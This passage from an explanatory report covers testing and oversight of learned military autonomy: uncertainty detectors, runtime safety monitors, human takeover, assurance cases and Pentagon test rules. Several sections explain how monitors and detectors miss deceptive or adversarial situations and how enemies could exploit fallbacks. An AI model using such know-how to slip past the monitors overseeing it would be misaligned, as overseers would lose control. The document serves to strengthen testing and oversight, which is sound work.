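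The split depends on what the models can observe. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, point out that if a model cannot identify a quantity from its inputs, that quantity behaves like random noise for the model, even if another sensor could measure it easily.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* converts a model's probabilities into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, used it on a robot that moves cups and inserts blocks. A language model that can also process images rated the predicted results of several movements against the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The method works as follows:

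1. Collect $N$ calibration cases and have people mark the correct options. Yuan and colleagues used 80 cases, half of them with ambiguous instructions.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. If several options are correct, use the lowest of their probabilities.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$. With 80 cases and an error rate of 15 per cent, this is the 69th score.
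4. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$.

If the 69th score is 0.7, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. A model that assigns 0.55 to pursuit, 0.35 to shadowing and 0.10 to turning back would then produce a set containing pursuit and shadowing. The robot in the experiment acts when the set contains one movement, asks a question when it contains several options, and requests physical guidance when it contains only "none of the above". KnowNo, an earlier robot planner described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), also acts on a single option and asks for help when there are several.

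In the cup task, people had to intervene for about 6 per cent of the robot's steps, compared with 16 per cent when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the requests.

The stated error rate depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Decisions within one task also affect each other, so Yuan and colleagues treat a whole sequence as one case and use its worst score. An enemy using a new tactic breaks the same-distribution assumption. During a feigned retreat, the model might give pursuit 0.95, and the prediction set would contain only pursuit. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to familiar kinds of ambiguity than to new situations. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that developers generally calibrate robot failure detectors under the original conditions, and that adding deliberately altered situations can make the detectors more robust.

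The error rate is also an average over all cases. If ambushes make up a tenth of cases, sets of options that include the right one in 95 per cent of other cases but never in an ambush still meet an 85 per cent target. The calibration cases also need correct answers, and for ambiguous tactical problems these come from a panel of officers who judge which actions are acceptable.

### How many alarms are real

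Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them in unfamiliar situations. Its detector catches 80 per cent of the unfamiliar ones and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest.

| Situation | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Familiar | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| All | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in seven is correct, and two unfamiliar situations raise no alarm. A policy that chooses a new heading every five seconds, like the one by Dantas and colleagues, would make these 1,000 decisions in 83 minutes and raise an alarm about every minute and a half. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar situations.

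The share of false alarms falls when unfamiliar situations become common. If 200 of the 1,000 decisions involve unfamiliar situations, the same detector raises 160 real alarms and 40 false ones. A crew that learned in peacetime that six alarms in seven are false might ignore them at the start of a war, when most are real.

### Tests on sequences of decisions

An 80 per cent detection rate with 5 per cent false alarms is optimistic for many kinds of change. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a trained policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They ran 20 episodes of 500 steps for each of nine kinds of change, and introduced the change a third of the way through each episode. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a changed step higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

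The table covers six of the nine changes and uses the detector with the highest AUROC for each. The maximum possible delay is 334 steps.

| Change | AUROC | Average delay before alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Engine control stuck | 0.919 | 45 |
| Craft's movement rescaled | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movement drifts gradually | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 323 |
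| Main engine has a different effect | 0.636 | 334 |

The detector that measured prediction error had the best overall AUROC, 0.874, compared with averages of 0.720 for ensemble disagreement and 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance. But it took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score from a separate set of normal flights. A detector that tracked patterns over recent steps had an average AUROC of 0.839 and raised its alarm after 49 steps, so it might be the better choice in practice.

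Mild changes were much harder to detect than severe ones. When Mittag and colleagues rescaled the craft's movement, the best detector's AUROC was 0.927 for the most severe change but only 0.608 for the mildest. To catch 95 per cent of changed steps across all nine kinds of change, the best detector would also have flagged 38 per cent of normal steps. In the 1,000-decision example, that would produce about 376 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. These results come from one simple game and one policy, so the exact figures won't carry over to combat.

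In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained policies to fly simulated drones through forests, with a fallback that slowed or stopped the drone when five predictors disagreed. One set of 36 missions had 27 crashes, and the fallback was not active in the last second before any of them.

Some monitors detect failure instead of unfamiliarity. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents one that checks for erratic actions and lack of progress, but it detects failures only as they happen. That is too late for an aircraft that has flown into an ambush, though it may be soon enough for a robot that keeps failing to grasp a cup.

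### Why deceptive situations escape

A detector that scores unfamiliarity from the current observation alone must give identical observations the same score. If a feigned retreat produces the same radar picture as a real one, no distance measure or ensemble can distinguish them at that moment. An enemy who wants to deceive the policy will try to create this match, so the most dangerous new situations may get the lowest scores.

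A detector may miss a change even when the observations contain signs of it. Khan and Šiljak used three models that predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. They made the floor slippery partway through 200 runs. The models' error in the block's position rose to 2.79 times normal, but their disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. A detector based on this disagreement, with its threshold set to give 5 per cent false alarms, flagged only 2 per cent of the slippery runs. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13 per cent, more than any physical change did.

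The models' predictions depended on the block's position but little on how it had responded to earlier pushes. The floor's friction was constant in training, so nothing there required the models to learn about it. All three models had this gap and made the same wrong prediction, so adding more models of the same kind would probably not help. Varying the friction in training might help, but the next change could be in something else that training held constant.

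Comparing predictions with what happened worked better, since the prediction error roughly doubled on the slippery floor. In the fighter example, a detector could predict that retreating aircraft will keep moving away, and raise an alarm when they turn back. Whether the alarm comes early enough depends on how far the policy has already pursued them.

Khan and Šiljak tested one task with only three models, which had much less training than the published version. Under familiar conditions, disagreement helped identify which predictions would be wrong, though much less so 15 steps ahead than one step ahead. Their results are good evidence that low disagreement does not prove a situation is familiar.

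### Looking again, falling back and overriding

Gathering more information suits the two fighters, provided the delay costs little, but not the long-range missile, whose position the sensors already show.

Falling back on a scripted agent helps only if the script does better than the policy in the situations that trigger the alarm. In the invented results for the attack policy, the script's success rate was 13 percentage points higher than the policy's against a new enemy tactic, but 19 points lower in new battles of a familiar kind. Suppose each of the 1,000 decisions is a battle, and the system switches to the script at every alarm. Switching at the eight real alarms gains about one victory, while switching at the 50 false ones loses more than nine. Switching increases total victories only when the new tactic appears in more than about 8 per cent of battles. Against the new enemy weapon,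 the script did worse than the policy, so switching would reduce the chance of victory even when the alarm was real.

Developers can reduce this problem by basing the threshold on harm instead of unfamiliarity. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a way to do this for a power grid. The method finds held-out situations where a learned policy does much worse than a reference policy on cost or risk, then sets the threshold so that a conventional controller takes over in a chosen share of them. A combat programme could do the same in simulation, at least for known kinds of failure.

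The Department of Defense describes *runtime assurance* as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, with authority to intervene and guide the system to a safe condition. Its responses range from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or shutdown. It doesn't need to recognise that a situation is new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one design in which a monitor calculates which states the system could reach in the next moments, and a safety controller takes over if any of them is unsafe.

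Lee tested such a monitor on the forest drones. It keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds, limits movement outside the camera's view and backs the drone along its own path when the drone gets too close to something. The table compares one policy with and without the monitor on the same 180 missions.

| Result | Policy alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crash | 72.2% | 22.2% |
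| Out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

The large improvement came from measuring distance to trees rather than from detecting unfamiliarity. But with the monitor, the policy failed 12 missions that it had completed alone. Overrides can also cause accidents. In a trial of an earlier version, 10 of 11 crashes happened while the monitor was steering. Testers therefore need to examine the monitor as thoroughly as the policy.

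A monitor can enforce only limits that someone has defined. The Department of Defense says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. A minimum altitude is easy to specify, but "do not follow a false retreat" is not, because whether a retreat is false depends on the enemy's intentions.

### Passing the case to a person

A person can take over only if there is enough time. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* gives a simple rule for cars:

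$$\frac{\text{distance to hazard} - \text{safe distance}}{\text{speed}} \ge T_{\text{react}} + T_{\text{control}} + T_{\text{stabilise}}.$$

If the time available is too short, the car strengthens its warning and takes action itself, such as braking. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* puts drivers' average reaction time at about 2.72 seconds. In its road tests, two cars gave only 0.47 and 0.56 seconds' warning before leaving their lane.

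The average takeover time is also a poor basis for a time limit, because many people take longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, an analysis of 129 studies, found that takeover times vary more when the average is longer. People respond faster when the situation is urgent, when they have practised a takeover and when the alert uses sound or vibration. Looking at another task or holding a device slows them down. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* measures takeover time only until manual driving starts and treats it as the minimum a driver needs. An officer who takes over from a policy during a battle also has to understand what the policy was doing and why the alarm sounded.

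A person who takes over control may simply accept the machine's recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. The advice was correct in many of those trials. When it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

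They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about the same as the public. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it appears to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Only about half the advice in the 516 trials was correct, so if all 229 counted cases were real rejections, cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

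Rejecting good information can be fatal. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew disregarded correct information from the ship's Aegis system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. The Patriot crew in 2003 made the opposite mistake by accepting incorrect information from their system.

The cadets gave their own answer before seeing any advice, which probably helped them resist bad recommendations. A handover display could also ask for the officer's assessment first, if there is time. The experiment did not measure whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which is the relevant question for the two missed cases out of 1,000. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

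### When combat allows no safe pause

People object that handing over an unfamiliar situation does not help in fast combat, because a system cannot stop and wait for instructions. They are right about the last seconds of a fight. The X-62A and an F-16, closing at 1,200 miles per hour, covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, less than half the average driver's reaction time. Lee similarly argues that drones need a safe action ready whenever their predictions become unreliable, because they cannot simply pause in the air.

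Many decisions come earlier, however. At the same closing speed, aircraft 40 nautical miles apart have more than two minutes before they meet, though missiles would shorten this. An alarm at that distance could still reach a pilot or ground controller, who might decide not to enter the fight. For alarms that come too late for a person to respond, commanders can also decide in advance what the system should do, such as turn away, hold fire or switch to a scripted defence.

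The action prepared for unfamiliar situations may itself be dangerous. Hovering keeps a drone from hitting trees in a forest, but makes it an easy target in a war. Turning away from an unfamiliar aircraft may expose a tanker that the policy was protecting. An enemy who learns that strange signals make the system withdraw can produce them on purpose, and a detector that works perfectly would then help the enemy.

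Testers should therefore include late alarms and deliberate false alarms in their trials, and compare the prepared action with letting the policy continue. If the prepared action does no better, a detector adds nothing in those seconds, and using the policy has to be justified by how well it performs then without help.

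## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field the system

Before a commander can use a policy, someone has to decide whether the simulated battles, live flights, red-team attacks and detector tests provide enough evidence. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The Department of Defense recommends this method in its guidebook on autonomous systems. Developers and testers state a top-level claim and break it into narrower claims that test results can support. They also record *defeaters*, reasons the argument might be wrong, and answer those they can.

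### A worked case for a missile-evasion policy

Suppose a fighter has a learned policy that takes control when a missile approaches, tries to escape it and then returns control to the pilot. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning against two types of simulated missile. A scripted manoeuvre already does the same job. The top-level claim is that version 3 of the policy gives the aircraft a better chance of surviving a missile attack than the script does, and keeps the aircraft within its flight limits. The figures in this example are invented.

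| Part of the claim | Evidence | Gap | Restriction on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the script against known missiles | Survives 71% of 2,000 fresh simulated attacks; the script survives 58% | Real missiles may behave differently | Only the two missile types with checked models |
| Flies the real aircraft as it flies the simulator | 60 live flights against a simulated missile all end as predicted | Up to 5% of flights could still differ; none went below 10,000 feet | Off below 10,000 feet |
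| Stays within flight limits | No breach in 3,000 simulated attacks | True rate could be 0.1%; no tests with a damaged aircraft | Off after a damage warning |
| Copes with a new missile | Survives 44% of attacks by a type withheld from training; the script survives 49% | Worse than the script | Script takes over if the missile is unidentified |
| Copes with an enemy who adapts | Red team fires two missiles ten seconds apart and wins 80 of 100 attacks, against 62 for the script | The enemy has a reliable way to win | Script takes over if there is more than one missile |
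| Recognises a new missile | Warning system flags 90% of new missiles and 4% of known ones | One new missile in ten passes as known | Review as soon as a new type appears |

The evidence refutes the claim as written but supports a narrower one, that the policy beats the script above 10,000 feet, in an undamaged aircraft, against a single missile of a known type. The developers still have to confirm the narrower claim with another batch of fresh attacks.

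One defeater is that the real missiles may turn more tightly than the simulated ones. The testers could rerun the 2,000 attacks with tighter-turning missiles. If the policy then survived 63 per cent of the attacks and the script 52 per cent, the lead would shrink only from 13 points to 11. The testers would then have answered the objection about turning, but not a similar one about the missile's sensor.

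Combining confidence across the parts is harder, as the department acknowledges. Suppose the narrower claim depends on four parts, and evaluators think each is 95 per cent likely to be true. If errors in the parts were independent, the chance that all four hold would be $0.95^4 \approx 81$ per cent, but it could be anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent depending on how the errors are linked. Here the simulated attacks and the live flights all used the same simulated missile, so one modelling error could undermine both. Stating such shared assumptions is probably more useful than calculating a single confidence figure.

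The restrictions also need checking, because some depend on equipment that can fail. Software can enforce the altitude limit easily, but the rule about unidentified missiles relies on the warning system. Suppose new missiles make up 20 per cent of single-missile attacks. Compared with always using the script, the restricted policy raises survival by

$$0.8 \times 0.96 \times 13 - 0.2 \times 0.10 \times 5 \approx 9.9 \text{ points}.$$

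Without the restriction, the gain would be 9.4 points, so the restriction seems hardly worth having unless the enemy changes its attacks. If the enemy switched to the new missile for 70 per cent of attacks, the gain would be 3.4 points with the restriction and only 0.4 without it.

An assurance case takes a lot of time to write and maintain, and a complicated one can be hard to follow. It can also become advocacy if the developers alone decide which objections to include. An independent team should therefore write its own list of defeaters before reading the developers' answers.

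### Certifying one task at a time

The restricted policy is still useful, and *task-based certification* lets a programme field it without waiting for the rest. The Department of Defense compares the method to training human operators, who earn certificates in stages. Testers judge whether the system can do a particular task in its intended environment, and withhold certificates for tasks where the evidence is too weak.

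The evasion policy might get a certificate for single known missiles above 10,000 feet. The certificate could be extended to lower altitudes after another set of live flights, and to pairs of missiles after a repair that a new red team can't defeat.

The comparison with human training has limits. A policy may not detect that it has left its certified conditions, whereas a pilot certified only for daytime flying will notice when it gets dark. Retraining a network can also damage old abilities, while a pilot who learns to fly in formation seldom forgets how to land. Testers who assess a retrained policy for a new certificate therefore need to check that it still meets the requirements of its existing ones.

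Certifying tasks separately can also miss problems in moving between them. Suppose the aircraft is certified for refuelling from a tanker and, separately, for evading missiles. If a missile approaches during refuelling, the policy must first move clear of the tanker, and neither certificate shows that it can. The department recommends breaking complex tasks into smaller ones, which helps locate faults, but testers still need to run the whole mission.

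### Testing after acceptance

Testing has to continue after the armed forces accept a system, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. The Department of Defense recommends monitoring fielded systems continuously, testing them regularly in realistic scenarios and having red teams keep attacking them.

Routine use can provide far more evidence than a test programme. If 200 aircraft each practise one evasion a month against a simulated missile, they produce 2,400 trials a year. A year without a breach of flight limits would put the breach rate below about 0.13 per cent, compared with 5 per cent after the 60 test flights. This assumes that the practice flights are independent and resemble operational ones. Practice flights would still provide no evidence about real missiles, and in peacetime there may be no real missile attacks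 to provide it.

The programme should decide in advance which results would lead it to restrict or ground the policy. Suppose the accepted breach rate is 0.05 per cent, or about one breach a year. At that rate, five or more breaches would occur by chance in fewer than one year in a hundred, so a fifth breach within a year would be a good reason to switch the policy off. A single breach that nearly caused a crash might justify the same decision.

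DoD Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon's rules for operational tests of AI, requires programme managers to set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. It also requires test organisations to support ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version, and ways to detect changes in its input data promptly. For the evasion policy, such a change might come from a new missile or a software update to the warning system. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version's certificates still fit the current threat.

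Testing after acceptance should add to the case for fielding rather than replace it. If a programme fields the policy for low-altitude use to find out whether it works there, instead of testing it there first, aircrews bear the risk that it doesn't.

### What the Pentagon's rules cover

Manual 5000.101 does not apply to the evasion policy. When the Department of Defense issued the manual in December 2024, it excluded "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" and promised an update once test procedures for them mature. The department now calls itself the Department of War, and its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the 2024 edition with no changes in July 2026.

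The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, so testers can count its correct and incorrect answers on a fixed dataset. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no list of correct actions to check against, and its own choices affect which situations it faces next. The manual's focus is therefore technically reasonable, but it leaves out some of the systems for which testers most need guidance, including AGAMOTTO, which uses reinforcement learning, and COA-GPT, which uses a language model.

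The exclusion does not prohibit fielding these systems. General Pentagon policy still requires developmental, operational and live-fire testing, and programmes can adopt the manual's methods voluntarily. One of the manual's most useful provisions is that testers should use contracts to obtain access to the training data, models and training settings. Without this access, the evasion policy's testers could not confirm that the supposedly new missile was absent from training.

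DoD Directive 3000.09 sets stricter rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Senior officials have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Under the directive, testing must be realistic and include analysis of unexpected behaviour, and weapons should work as intended against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. A test against opponents that never change their tactics would not meet that standard, but the directive lets each programme decide how capable the test opponent should be.

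It also has detailed rules on changes, which the Department of Defense reproduces in its guidebook. After the first operational tests, any change to the weapon requires tests to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded and to identify new operating states. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, can order more tests of each new state. Changes in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

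These rules fit software with distinct modes better than they fit a neural network. Retraining might leave the modes called "search" and "attack" unchanged but alter which manoeuvre the network chooses in each. The safety tests would still apply but might not reveal a drop in success against a rare tactic. A programme should treat every retrained network as a new version, even if its list of modes stays the same.

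The evasion policy probably falls outside this directive too, because it neither selects nor engages targets. The guidebook recommends, but does not require, applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems. Other definitions might give different results. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This might bring some planning software under the directive, but would not obviously include a policy that only dodges missiles.

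The directive is under revision. It dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the update kept the requirement for commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so programmes need to check whether a new edition has replaced the 2023 requirements described here.

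### Britain and the 2023 declaration

The United Kingdom has a policy on dependable AI in defence, JSP 936. It has also endorsed the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which gives a common standard for comparing the UK with the United States. According to the Department of Defense, 58 nations had endorsed the declaration by September 2025, including France, Japan and Australia but not Russia, China or India.

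The declaration is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers military AI in general, so it would include the evasion policy. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. For systems that keep learning, this includes checking that critical safety features have not degraded. The declaration also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and for training users to understand the system's limits.

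The American directive is more specific than the declaration about who must approve a weapon and what happens after a change to it. The declaration leaves these decisions to each state. The evasion policy's assurance case would satisfy much of the declaration, particularly if pilots learned the restrictions. But the declaration sets no failure rate or number of trials, so it would not be enough to decide whether 60 live flights were sufficient.

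### Speed and the capacity to test

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats slow fielding as a risk in itself. Delays in weapons programmes give this view considerable support. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with ten in 2019. A policy trained against today's missiles could be badly out of date after 12 years.

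The timetable for autonomous systems is much shorter. The Pentagon wants its new command for drones and other autonomous systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

NSPM-11 also aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, which reports the senator's warning about the risks of compressing test timelines or reducing safeguards. In his letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. The memorandum still requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

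Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the test is to find a serious fault and how many attacks happen in the meantime. In the worked case, the script loses 42 aircraft in 100 attacks and a sound policy loses 29. Suppose a policy with a serious fault would lose 80, and a test would always find the fault, in which case the air force would keep the script.

| Chance of a serious fault | Losses per 100 attacks if fielded at once | Losses per 100 attacks after the test | Attacks needed after the test for each attack during it |
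|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.1 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 39.2 | 31.6 | 0.4 |

If the chance of a fault is 10 per cent, testing first saves aircraft only if at least 2.1 attacks follow the test for every attack during it. If the chance is 20 per cent, fewer than one attack after the test for every attack during it is enough. In peacetime there may be no attacks during the test, so the delay does little harm. In the middle of a war, a long test could lead to more aircraft losses than it prevents. The calculation understates the case for immediate fielding in one respect, because an air force might notice a fault after the first losses and switch the policy off.

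A quicker test of the same quality would reduce the harm from delay, so both sides have reason to want one. GAO argues for faster and earlier testing rather than longer testing at the end. It says people often blame tests for delays when the tests have only exposed unrealistic plans. It checked Pentagon policies for four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using *digital twins* (computer models that mirror a real system) and collecting regular feedback from users. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these, but those covering most weapons spending largely left them out. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The shared simulation tools that CNAS proposed could also make testing quicker.

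These improvements need people to carry them out, and the Pentagon has been reducing central oversight. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to eliminate functions that the law does not require or that duplicate other work, and to cut civilian staff. A November memorandum called for modern test infrastructure and more adaptable testing, but also for less test oversight. GAO had sent its draft to the Pentagon by then and did not assess the effect of the November changes.

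The cuts affect the office that approves operational test plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate. They do not directly remove the people who run most tests, because the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations. Under the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the office also decides which changes to a fielded weapon require more testing. Frequent software updates would increase that work while the office has fewer staff. If the office cannot keep up, programmes may have to wait for decisions or go ahead with less independent scrutiny.

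Congress has considered making some of the requirements harder to remove. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in 2026. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the defence bill would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Such reports could help legislators judge whether faster fielding was causing more failures, if the Pentagon also recorded how often and under what conditions it used each system.
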